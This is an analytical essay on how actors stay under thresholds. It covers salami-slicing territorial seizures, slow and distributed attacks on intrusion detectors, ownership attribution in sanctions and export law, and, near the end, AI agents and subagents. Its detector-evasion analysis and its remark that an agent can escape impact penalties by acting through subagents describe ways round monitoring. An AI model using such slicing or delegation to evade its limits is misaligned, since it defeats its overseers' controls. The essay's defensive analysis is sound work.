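Maass derives five conditions under which salami tactics are most attractive and illustrates them with the US annexation of Florida and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine.

In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge in September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In March 1812, 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, organised by another of his agents, seized Amelia Island in East Florida. Madison disowned the agent when Britain protested, but told Georgia's governor not to make the rebels hand the area back to Spain. US forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St Augustine.

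Spain ceded Florida in 1819. In return it got a fixed border further west, and the US agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the treaty and was now president, told his envoy in newly independent Mexico to ask about moving that border.

| Condition | Florida, 1810–1819 | Georgia and Ukraine, 2008 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
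| Retaliation would be costly | War could have cost Spain its rebellious American colonies | Russia had nuclear weapons |
| The gain is hard to reverse | By 1818 Spain held only one fort | Russian troops quickly took Crimea's parliament, airports and bases |
| The seizure is cheap | The US relied mainly on agents, rebels and militias | Russia faced much weaker local forces |
| The challenger can calm fears of further seizures | Madison blamed private adventurers | Vladimir Putin blamed local "self-defense groups" |
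| Further gains are possible | East Florida lay beyond West Florida | Eastern Ukraine lay beyond Crimea |

In the ten-piece model, the first two conditions raise the defender's expected losses from responding or lower the response's chance of success, and calming the defender's fears lowers *p*. The remaining two make a seizure more attractive to the challenger. Blaming rebels or unmarked soldiers also helps the challenger because there is no agreed rule for attribution, so the defender has to prove who sent them while deciding whether to fight.

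Maass chose these two cases because they fit the model closely, and the challenger succeeded in both. They show how the five conditions can work together, but not how often a state meets all five and still fails or does not act.

The model also covers a state that expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. Putin probably expected sanctions over Crimea in 2014, and by the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass explains this by the value Putin placed on the naval base at Sevastopol and on keeping Ukraine out of NATO, and by the low chance that anyone would reverse the annexation.

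Three months after Maass published his article in November 2021, Russia abandoned small steps and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine fought back, and Western governments sent weapons and imposed much heavier sanctions. Their reaction fits a threshold that the earlier seizures had stayed below. But the five conditions do not predict when a successful challenger will switch from small seizures to trying to take the rest at once.

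### Garrisons, red lines and counter-attacks

A *tripwire* is a force too small to win a battle but important enough that an attack on it would draw its country into a war. Schelling's example was West Berlin, which Soviet forces never invaded. The 7,000 American soldiers there could not have defeated the Soviet army, but he wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there.

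Altman's finding that states tend to target places without garrisons is consistent with the idea that garrisons deter seizures, but doesn't prove it. Governments may station troops mainly in the places they value most and would defend anyway.

Several garrisons in Maass's cases did not fight. The Spanish forts at Mobile, St Marks and Pensacola surrendered, and in 2014 Ukraine's new government told its troops in Crimea not to resist. The government knew that Russia might use reinforcements as a pretext for a wider intervention. The U.S. Army War College's *Defining and deterring faits accomplis* puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. A tripwire works only if the challenger expects someone to fight after it attacks the garrison.

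A tripwire can also commit a country to a place it doesn't want to defend. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under attack, so the US would have had to rescue them or watch its ally suffer a disaster. Schelling thought the US had no real wish to take risks for the island. China kept up enough military pressure to make a withdrawal look like a defeat.

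Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter faits accomplis, but warns that stationing troops in a disputed area can itself be a provocation. In 2018 he called it a serious vulnerability that Japan had no tripwire on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, and thought Japan's chance to send one was shrinking as China grew stronger. Maass prefers forces that can hold out for a while, such as the battalions NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states. If the defenders can prevent a quick victory, the challenger has to choose between giving up and starting a larger war. Such forces cost more than a tripwire, and a government may not want to pay for them in a place that matters little to it.

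Another remedy is to draw the red line more precisely. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argued that red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole, for example, was vague, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide that they had no duty to knock it down. Their commitment to West Berlin was clearer because it covered a well-defined area full of Western troops.

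With an exact line, the challenger also knows how far it can go, just as a depositor who knows the $10,000 threshold knows how much cash to bring. Schelling suggested that a state might instead gain a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to, like someone who sets a few booby traps at random. This is similar to measuring a bank on a random date, but an unlucky border incident could start a war rather than raise a capital requirement.

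Defenders can also try to take the territory back. Altman's data include 84 initial seizures and 28 immediate counter-seizures, which suggests that victims do this fairly often. Some attempts succeed, but with heavy loss of life. A few dozen Royal Marines did not deter Argentina from taking the Falklands, but Britain recaptured the islands in a war that killed about 900 people. Altman counted 36 island seizures, including recaptures, between 1918 and 2018, and the Falklands War was the only war among them. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases.

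A counter-attack can also give the challenger an excuse to take more. In August 2008, after attacks by separatists, Georgia's president ordered an assault on the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Putin called Russia's invasion a response to that assault, and within five days Georgia had lost any prospect of recovering South Ossetia and a second region, Abkhazia.

Schelling and Maass both point to less burdensome responses. If a response reliably saves a piece in the ten-piece model and involves a loss of less than 1 for the defender, every piece is worth resisting for, and the defender can judge each one separately. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and threatened to resist removal. President Truman stopped supplies to the French army until it withdrew. But France depended completely on American supplies, whereas Russia was far less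 dependent on the West in 2014, and sanctions did not make it leave Crimea.

### Reefs in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea and has expanded its control there largely by sending patrols and building on reefs. This avoids most of the acts that would usually cross a red line, because an empty reef has no garrison to attack. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, soon to be US secretary of state, said China must stop building islands and would not be allowed access to those it had built. The US never enforced the second demand, which would have meant blocking Chinese ships from bases they already used. Altman cites the statement as an example of relying too much on threats.

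After finding Chinese structures on Mischief Reef in 1995, the Philippines set up a tripwire on nearby Second Thomas Shoal. In 1999 it deliberately ran an old warship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground there and kept a few marines on board. China's coastguard put pressure on the marines by harassing their supply boats, but China did not storm the ship in the 25 years after the grounding.

In May 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. set a more exact threshold, saying that if China deliberately killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war. On 17 June Chinese coastguards carrying knives and an axe confronted a supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Philippine government did not call this an armed attack, which is the condition for invoking its defence treaty with the US. In July the Philippines and China reached a provisional arrangement on supplies.

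A tripwire also has to stay in place. Altman warned in 2018 that China could take islands in the Spratlys, the group that includes both reefs, without firing a shot if bad weather forced their occupants to leave temporarily. In 1999, Pakistani troops similarly occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India fought for more than two months to get them back, although both countries had nuclear weapons.

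## Tests of intrusion detectors against slow and divided attacks

Computer network operators may have a record of every connection and still not know which of thousands of small events belong to an attack. They rely on *intrusion detectors*, which search network traffic or login records for signs of an attack. Researchers test these detectors with staged attacks or with records from real networks.

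### What a count per address leaves out

A common rule raises an alarm when one internet address produces a set number of failed logins within a minute. It combines a one-minute lookback window with an attribution rule that treats each address as a separate actor. An attacker can stay below the alarm threshold by making guesses hours apart or spreading them across many addresses.

Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, described a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. Even at the busiest time, all the addresses together made only 20 attempts an hour. But the usernames advanced in alphabetical order from one address to the next, so a person reading the log could see that the attempts belonged together.

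Lowering the limit on failed logins would catch more attackers, but also people who have forgotten their passwords. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) examines eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Legitimate users rarely failed more than ten times in an hour before getting in. A limit of 20 failures an hour on one server caught 7,476 addresses, which averaged 383 attempts each. The rule is therefore worth keeping, but it finds only attackers who make many guesses quickly from one address.

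### Messages that arrive in pieces

A detector can also miss an attack inside a single message. Internet traffic may travel in pieces that the receiving computer puts back together. A detector that searches for known attack text reads a copy of the traffic, so it has to assemble the pieces exactly as the receiving computer does. Otherwise it may check a different message from the one that computer assembles.

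Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four commercial products with a request that all four recognised as an attack when it arrived whole. When the request was divided in one standard way, all four missed it in every test, although the target computer could reassemble it correctly. They tested three of the products on a network with no other traffic, which was enough to expose errors of logic but not to show how many false alarms the products would raise on a busy network.

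Intrusion detectors still sometimes reassemble a message differently from the computer that receives it. In *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues tested three widely used detectors on messages in which two overlapping pieces supply different content for the same part. Depending on the detector and the protocol, the detector and the receiving computers reassembled between 3% and 78% of the test cases differently. One cause is that operating systems have changed since the detectors' developers copied their behaviour. In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), two detectors matched the receiving computers on every pair of pieces tested, but in most combinations of detector and operating system they differed on some sets of three.

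These are percentages of test cases, not of real attacks. Because ordinary traffic rarely contains conflicting overlaps, a detector can raise an alarm at the overlap itself, much as US law punishes splitting cash deposits even when the money is lawful.

### Evidence that builds up without a window

Before breaking in, attackers often *scan* a network, contacting many of its addresses to see which ones answer. Scanners don't know which addresses are active, so most of their contacts fail. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used this pattern to detect scans.

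The detector assumes that a harmless computer's first contact with a new address succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. A scanner's first contact is therefore four times as likely to fail, so each failure multiplies the evidence that the computer is a scanner by four, and each success divides it by four. The detector raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 99 to 1 and clears the computer at 1 to 99. Four failures in a row are enough to raise the alarm, since 4⁴ is 256. Waiting between contacts doesn't help the scanner, because the evidence doesn't expire.

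In theory, identifying a scanner takes an average of 5.4 contacts. If 40% of a scanner's contacts succeeded, the average would rise to 11.8, because scanners would look more like other hosts.

Jung and colleagues compared this test with two counting rules, using a day of traffic from the Berkeley laboratory.

| Rule | Scanners caught | Alarms that were correct | Average contacts before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
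| Sequential test | 96% | 96% | 4 |
| 20 different addresses (Bro) | 15% | 100% | 21 |
| 5 addresses in 60 seconds (Snort) | 13% | 62% | 14 |

The comparison is biased towards the sequential test. Jung and colleagues did not know for certain which computers were scanners, so they counted the 121 that Bro had flagged and another 692 whose contacts had mostly failed. The test also looks for failed contacts, and they called their argument "nearly circular". The better evidence is that the test caught all 121 of Bro's scanners, about five times sooner than Bro did. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) describes another difficulty. Computers and services on many networks come and go, so a harmless visitor's contacts fail more often.

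The test also evaluates each source separately. At Berkeley, 54,921 computers had a suspicious failure rate, but only 692 had contacted the four addresses needed for a decision. Many of the rest may have been harmless, but a scan split across enough sources would be hidden among them. Jung and colleagues left such distributed scans out of their study.

### Failures across a whole laboratory

Javed and Paxson looked for divided password guessing by first counting failed logins across the whole laboratory, regardless of source. They grouped logins into batches of 100 because a failure rate from a quiet hour with four logins would mean little. An ordinary batch contained seven failures on average.

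Their detector uses a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from normal. After each batch, it adds the number of failures minus 12 to a running score, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. The score therefore tends to fall by five per batch in normal conditions and to rise by five if an attacker adds ten failures to every batch. The table gives their calculations for four alarm levels and converts the gap between false alarms into time at the laboratory's usual five batches a day.

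| Alarm level | Batches needed to detect the attack | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | About a month |
| 20 | 5 | About 2 years |
| 30 | 7 | About 55 years |
| 40 | 9 | About 1,400 years |

Raising the alarm threshold by ten makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and delays detection by only two batches. Javed and Paxson chose a threshold of 20, at which the attacker makes about 50 guesses before the alarm.

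Real logins were less regular than the calculation assumes. After the researchers removed attacks from the records, the detector raised 12 false alarms over eight years. The paper gives the expected number as 16, but a rate of one every two years would give about four.

In the full records, the detector and a second stage of analysis flagged 99 periods of distributed guessing, nine of them false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 addresses. Attackers broke in during two campaigns, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them. The attackers' addresses made only about two attempts per computer per hour. Counting each address's attempts across the whole laboratory could have caught many of these campaigns, but in three the attempts were too infrequent for even that method to detect.

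The site-wide total shows that an attack is probably under way but not which addresses are taking part, so Javed and Paxson needed a test to link the addresses. In 62 of the 90 periods the addresses had tried the same set of computers, and in 25 they had tried the same username, "root". Javed and Paxson did much of this sorting by hand and mistook 37 harmless computers for attackers. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr propose linking addresses by the software they use, because an attacker is likely to run the same program everywhere.

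Nobody knew how many attacks the records contained, so the researchers could measure how often an alarm was right but not how many attacks the detector missed. They estimated that someone making up to 45 guesses a day, or more than 16,000 a year, could on average avoid detection.

### Why smaller slices get further

The weakness can be calculated for any detector of this kind. Suppose a monitor takes one measurement per step. During harmless activity, the measurements are normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and an attack adds δ to each one. A CUSUM detector tuned to δ adds (δ/σ²)(*x* − δ/2) to its score for each measurement *x*. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely *x* is during an attack than without one. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches *h*.

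During the attack *x* averages δ, so the score rises by δ²/2σ² per step on average. It therefore takes about 2σ²*h*/δ² steps to reach *h*. By then the attack has added a total of about 2σ²*h*/δ, which is δ times the number of steps.

The alarm level *h* depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 result that setting *h* to the natural logarithm of γ keeps false alarms at least γ steps apart on average. For γ = 10,000, *h* is 9.2. The table uses this level with σ = 1 and compares the detector with an exact cap of 20 units.

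| Added per step (δ) | Steps before alarm | Total before alarm | Total under an exact cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 184 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 1,840 | 20 |

An attacker who makes each slice ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps before the alarm goes off, and so gets ten times as much through. The table somewhat overstates the difference, because a detector tuned to fainter attacks raises fewer false alarms at the same *h*. For δ = 0.1, the operator could lower *h* to about 4 and still have roughly 10,000 steps between false alarms. The total that gets through before the alarm would then be about 80, still more than four times the total for δ = 1.

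In another respect, the table is too favorable to the defender, because it assumes that the detector is tuned to the attack. If the attack adds less than half of the δ the operator planned for, the score tends to fall, and the alarm will go off only by chance. Javed and Paxson tuned their detector by subtracting 12, which is the normal seven failures plus half of the ten they wanted to detect.

A better calculation on the same measurements would not remove the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) describes a 1986 proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate, provided the defender knows the distribution of the measurements before and after the attack begins. To do better, a defender needs less noisy data or a measurement that attacks affect more strongly.

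The exact cap does not have this weakness. If a system blocks any act that would take the total above 20, taking smaller slices only slows the attacker down, unless the total resets. But the system has to measure the harm directly. The laboratory could count failed logins exactly, but not how many came from attackers. With about 500 logins a day and seven failures per hundred, its own staff would use up a cap of 20 failures within a day. An exact cap is more useful for something the operator wants to limit no matter who is responsible, such as the money leaving an account.

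### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the Berkeley comparison, the sequential test wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless computers, or about 1%. Almost all 30 were web crawlers, which visit many addresses for search engines, or proxies, which pass on other people's traffic. Only 4% of the alarms were false, partly because more than a fifth of the computers in the comparison (813 of 3,624) counted as scanners.

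Suppose instead that only 100 of 100,000 computers are attackers. With the same error rates, the test catches 96 of them and wrongly flags about 1,070 others, so 92% of the alarms are false. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

Berkeley used Bro's alarms to block addresses automatically, so a false alarm could cut off a legitimate visitor. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker might provoke such blocks to disrupt a network. An operator may prefer to have staff check each alarm, but then the number they can read limits how sensitive the detector can be.

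### How well test traffic represents real networks

Simulated traffic can make a detector look faster than it would be in practice. If every login at Berkeley had failed independently with a probability of 7%, the number of failures per batch would have had a standard deviation of about 2.6. Javed and Paxson estimated 4.2 from the real records, because some people make more errors than others and one failure often leads to another. The real variance was almost three times as large, so by the formula above, detection at the same alarm level would take almost three times as long.

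Recorded traffic is more realistic, but it reflects the network it came from. Jung and colleagues used traffic from two research laboratories with few firewalls. About 4% of the addresses were active at one and 42% at the other, and this share affects how often a scanner's connection attempts fail. A detector's error rates would be different at a company that blocks most outside connections.

Many researchers now use *provenance-based* detectors to catch long intrusions, which may last months. These detectors record which program started another and which files and connections each one used, then look for suspicious chains of events. Because they link events by cause and effect, they can in principle connect two events weeks apart without relying on a shared address or a short time window.

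*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives reasons for caution about published scores for these detectors. One measure counts an attack as detected if the detector finds a single malicious event. One event may be enough to start an investigation, but analysts still have to find the rest of the attack among many harmless events. Scores are also too high if researchers adjust a detector using information from the test period, and they can vary with the random values used to start training. A difference between two published scores may therefore be weak evidence of which design is better at finding slow attacks.

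Real examples of slow attacks are also hard to get. *immUNITY* (2026), which presents a detector for slow and low-volume attacks, examined internet traffic recorded in Japan in 2024 and New York in 2019. The researchers found no examples of some attacks they wanted to study, including password guessing, so they added them artificially. The traffic may have contained no such attacks, or the researchers may have missed them. They relied largely on Zeek, the current name for Bro, to label the traffic, so they could have counted an attack that Zeek missed as harmless.

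## Treating affiliates, accounts, copies and subagents as one actor

The password guessers at the Berkeley laboratory spread their attempts over thousands of addresses, and people can evade any per-actor limit in the same way. If each actor may do up to *T* and one party can appear as *m* actors, that party can do up to *mT* without waiting for a lookback window to pass. The attribution rule therefore matters as much as the threshold. Sanctions and export laws contain some of the most detailed attribution rules, which set out when a company is treated as its owner.

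### Half of a company

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and companies on its sanctions list. To stop them from hiding assets in unlisted companies, it also treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* notes that OFAC has historically applied this 50 Percent Rule to nominal ownership, not control.

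Suppose Ivan, who is sanctioned, owns 50% of Alpha, which owns 50% of Beta, which owns 50% of Gamma. Multiplying the shares gives Ivan only 12.5% of Gamma, but OFAC applies its 50% test at each link. Alpha counts as sanctioned because Ivan owns half of it, Beta because Alpha owns half of it, and Gamma because Beta owns half of it.

Now suppose Ivan owns 49% of Alpha, Alpha owns all of Beta, and Beta owns all of Gamma. Ivan's share of Gamma is almost four times as large as before, yet none of the three companies counts as sanctioned. If Olga, who is also sanctioned, then buys 1% of Alpha, their combined stake reaches 50% and all three companies count as sanctioned, even if she and Ivan have never met.

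Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* reports that OFAC reversed its earlier guidance in August 2014 and began adding sanctioned owners' stakes together. If OFAC tested each owner separately, two sanctioned partners could own 98% of a company between them and keep it off the list.

An owner with 51% might also move 2% to a relative. If the property is in the US or a US person holds it, OFAC does not recognise such a transfer without its permission. Transfers elsewhere can be harder to judge. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) tells companies to check whether a sanctioned person has really given up an interest in the property. Warning signs include a sale below market value, a transfer to family members, and a former owner who still uses the property. In one case, Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company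 to four foundations, each benefiting one of his four children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and blocked the foundations' payments through US banks.

In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, $216 million for managing money for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian. The firm had a legal opinion that a sanctioned person owned less than 50% of the investing company. OFAC replied that the firm's managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew and knew that Kerimov retained an interest.

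The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. The GVA case is weak evidence for this because the managers knew whose money it was. But in another case that Jenner & Block describes, a trustee paid $1.1 million because OFAC thought the trustee should have known that a sanctioned person still controlled the trust's decisions. An honest investor may find that standard much harder to apply than a percentage.

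### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. Until September 2025, these restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. A supplier to a subsidiary still needed a licence if it knew that the goods would go on to the listed parent.

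The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions on listed entities to companies they own at least 50% of, alone or together (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*). Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for one year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the suspension to trade talks in which China agreed to suspend its new restrictions on rare earth exports. In the meantime, the older "legally distinct" standard applies (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

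The Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically in November 2026 unless BIS took further action (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Listed companies themselves have remained restricted throughout, but for now they can escape much of the restrictions' effect by buying through subsidiaries.

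### Control and concerted action

A control test is based on who makes a company's decisions. It would cover Alpha if Ivan owned 49% and chose the managers, and it might leave out Gamma if somebody else ran it. But influence may leave no record, and its limits can be hard to determine.

British sanctions law covers companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London suggested that President Putin could be deemed to control everything in Russia. Its remarks were not needed to decide the case, and a High Court judge soon took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, looking for actual rather than potential influence over a company. Under a test based on potential influence, thousands of unrelated businesses would have been treated as controlled by Putin.

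Concerted-action tests, like the US rule on shareholder groups, can link people with no ownership tie, but they depend on evidence of coordination. Ivan and Olga would count separately under such a test if they had never met, whereas OFAC adds up their stakes either way.

### Identities without a trusted authority

These legal tests start with named people and registered companies, but an identity on a computer network may be just an account or an address. Microsoft researcher John Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave its name to attacks in which one party pretends to be many.

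Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through messages and have no trusted authority to certify identities. A member can test whether two identities belong to different computers by sending each a hard puzzle at the same time, since one ordinary computer could not solve both before the deadline. But a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ρ members, rounded down. If the puzzles must be easy enough for a laptop, someone with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can present 1,000 identities.

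Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. If newcomers take it on different days, one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and present any number of identities. Requiring *q* existing members to vouch for each newcomer doesn't solve the problem either, because a party that already controls *q* identities can admit as many more as it likes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, one party can always present several identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how closely they coordinate. Some defences are still useful. A $10 fee per account would make 1,000 accounts cost $10,000, which may deter someone who expects to gain less than that. An authority such as a passport office can work better than a fee, but it cannot stop a customer from recruiting friends with valid passports.

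### Copies and subagents

A depositor who wants to appear as ten people has to find nine friends and trust them with the cash, while the operator of an AI agent can start nine more copies in seconds. Many agents can also start *subagents*, which are agents that carry out parts of a task.

Suppose each agent may pay out $10,000 and start three subagents with the same allowance. The original agent, its three subagents and their nine subagents can together pay out $130,000. If subagents instead share the original agent's allowance, the total stays at $10,000 however many there are. An agent can also avoid some penalties on its impact by acting through subagents, if those penalties cover only its own actions.

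Copies of a model share *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. But thousands of unrelated customers may use the same weights at once, so a spending limit that added up all their payments would block customers because of other people's spending. The limit would also miss a customer who divided a job between models from two companies.

Copies of a model may act together even without a common owner or an agreement. If ten investment funds ask the same model which railway to invest in, each may buy 4.9% of the same company. A concerted-action test might not link the funds, because none of them knew what the others were doing.

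Which agents to count together depends on the purpose of the limit. A spending limit protects a customer's money, so it should add up what every model and subagent spends for that customer. A limit on losses from faulty software should add up losses across all copies running the same weights, since a single fault in those weights could cost each of 1,000 customers $50.

### Identifiers and traceable delegation

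To add up a customer's payments across many agents, a bank has to know who each agent works for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would present signed credentials that identify the user, the agent and the authority the user has given it. If each agent passed a signed part of its authority to its subagents, the bank could follow the chain back to the user.

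*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for linking an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible. In February 2026, a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to software agents. These are mostly designs and plans, so they do not show how hard such identifiers would be to evade.

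A signed chain of delegation proves who authorized an agent, but not that two users are acting independently. Users can also lend or sell their credentials. Identifiers help only if banks and websites refuse or at least restrict agents that don't have one. Otherwise an evader can leave the identifier out.

### 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that three Chinese companies ran three coordinated campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a common way to make smaller models, but Anthropic says these companies breached its terms by doing it.

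| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

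In all, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account on average. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account over the whole campaign could therefore have let most of the traffic through, depending on how evenly the companies spread it. Limits on single requests would not have worked either, because one typical prompt asked for data analysis with clear reasoning, which an ordinary customer might also want. Anthropic found the pattern in tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, sent from hundreds of accounts.

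The companies reached Claude through resellers that replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An identifier for each account holder would have led Anthropic to the reseller, but Anthropic would still have needed the reseller to disclose whom it was serving.

Anthropic only needed to show that accounts belonged together to stop the traffic, but it also had to know who was behind them to accuse a company publicly. The strongest evidence it described for this is the matches with employees' profiles. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours in response to a new Claude model, which suggests that the accounts were centrally directed but doesn't show who directed them.

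Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its accusation does not include the underlying records or an estimate of how often it wrongly links accounts. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

### What AI laws add together

AI laws usually apply to a model or company above a certain size, so legislators have to decide which training runs, companies and data centres to count together.

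| Rule | What counts towards the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, models | Initial training and later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations |
| California, large developers | Yearly revenue of the developer and its affiliates | $500 million |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Cumulative training computation | 10²⁵ operations |
| EU, companies that modify someone else's model | Computation used for the modification | One-third of the original model's |
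| US, remote computing | Computing power supplied from one data centre or several linked ones | 12 million units of processing performance |

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law's threshold counts computation used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵ therefore passes the threshold of 10²⁶, although neither stage does so alone. The count has no time limit, so waiting a year before fine-tuning makes no difference.

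SB 53 places extra duties on large developers, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the revenue test includes affiliates. If a laboratory earns $300 million and a sister company under the same parent earns $250 million, the laboratory counts as large. The law defines affiliates by control, so the revenue of an investor without control is not counted.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the capabilities that make it a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines treat later changes by the original developer as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's computation, and its duties then cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

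The EU's separate test protects a small firm from becoming responsible for a model it has barely changed, but it may also let several firms change a model substantially without any of them becoming responsible for it. If three firms modify a model in turn, each using 30% as much computation as the original took, they add 90% in total, but each stays below the one-third threshold. The guidelines describe this threshold as indicative and allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission might still treat the result as a new model. The test also requires a firm to know how much computation went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for firms that can't find out.

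Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from someone else's model. The developer benefits from the computation that produced the other model, but neither California's threshold nor the EU's appears to count it.

US export rules have a similar problem with rented chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS (2026) said its new rule was designed to prevent this.

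BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule thus treats subsidiaries like their ultimate parents, although BIS had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule only ten days earlier.

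Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres therefore exceeds it, but one that rents 500 in each of three unlinked data centres does not, despite having 1,500 in total. This is like depositing $9,000 at each of three banks. Splitting up the chips makes it harder to train one large model, but matters much less for running many separate copies of one.

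A data centre can't escape the rule by acquiring chips for a permitted use and later renting them to a Chinese company, because the rule also covers changes of use.

### Privacy and false links

Attributing actions more reliably requires collecting more information about people who have done nothing wrong. Under the new US rule, data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An identifier that tracked a person's agents across every bank, shop and website would make the agents' actions easy to add up, but it would also record much of the person's life.

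*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reduce this conflict. A trusted issuer would give each person one credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they were a real person without revealing who they were. The website could then limit each person to one account. But the credential would look different to every website, so websites could not combine their records. Three banks using it could each apply a limit per person, but only someone able to connect their records, such as a government agency that receives reports from all three, could add up one customer's deposits across them.

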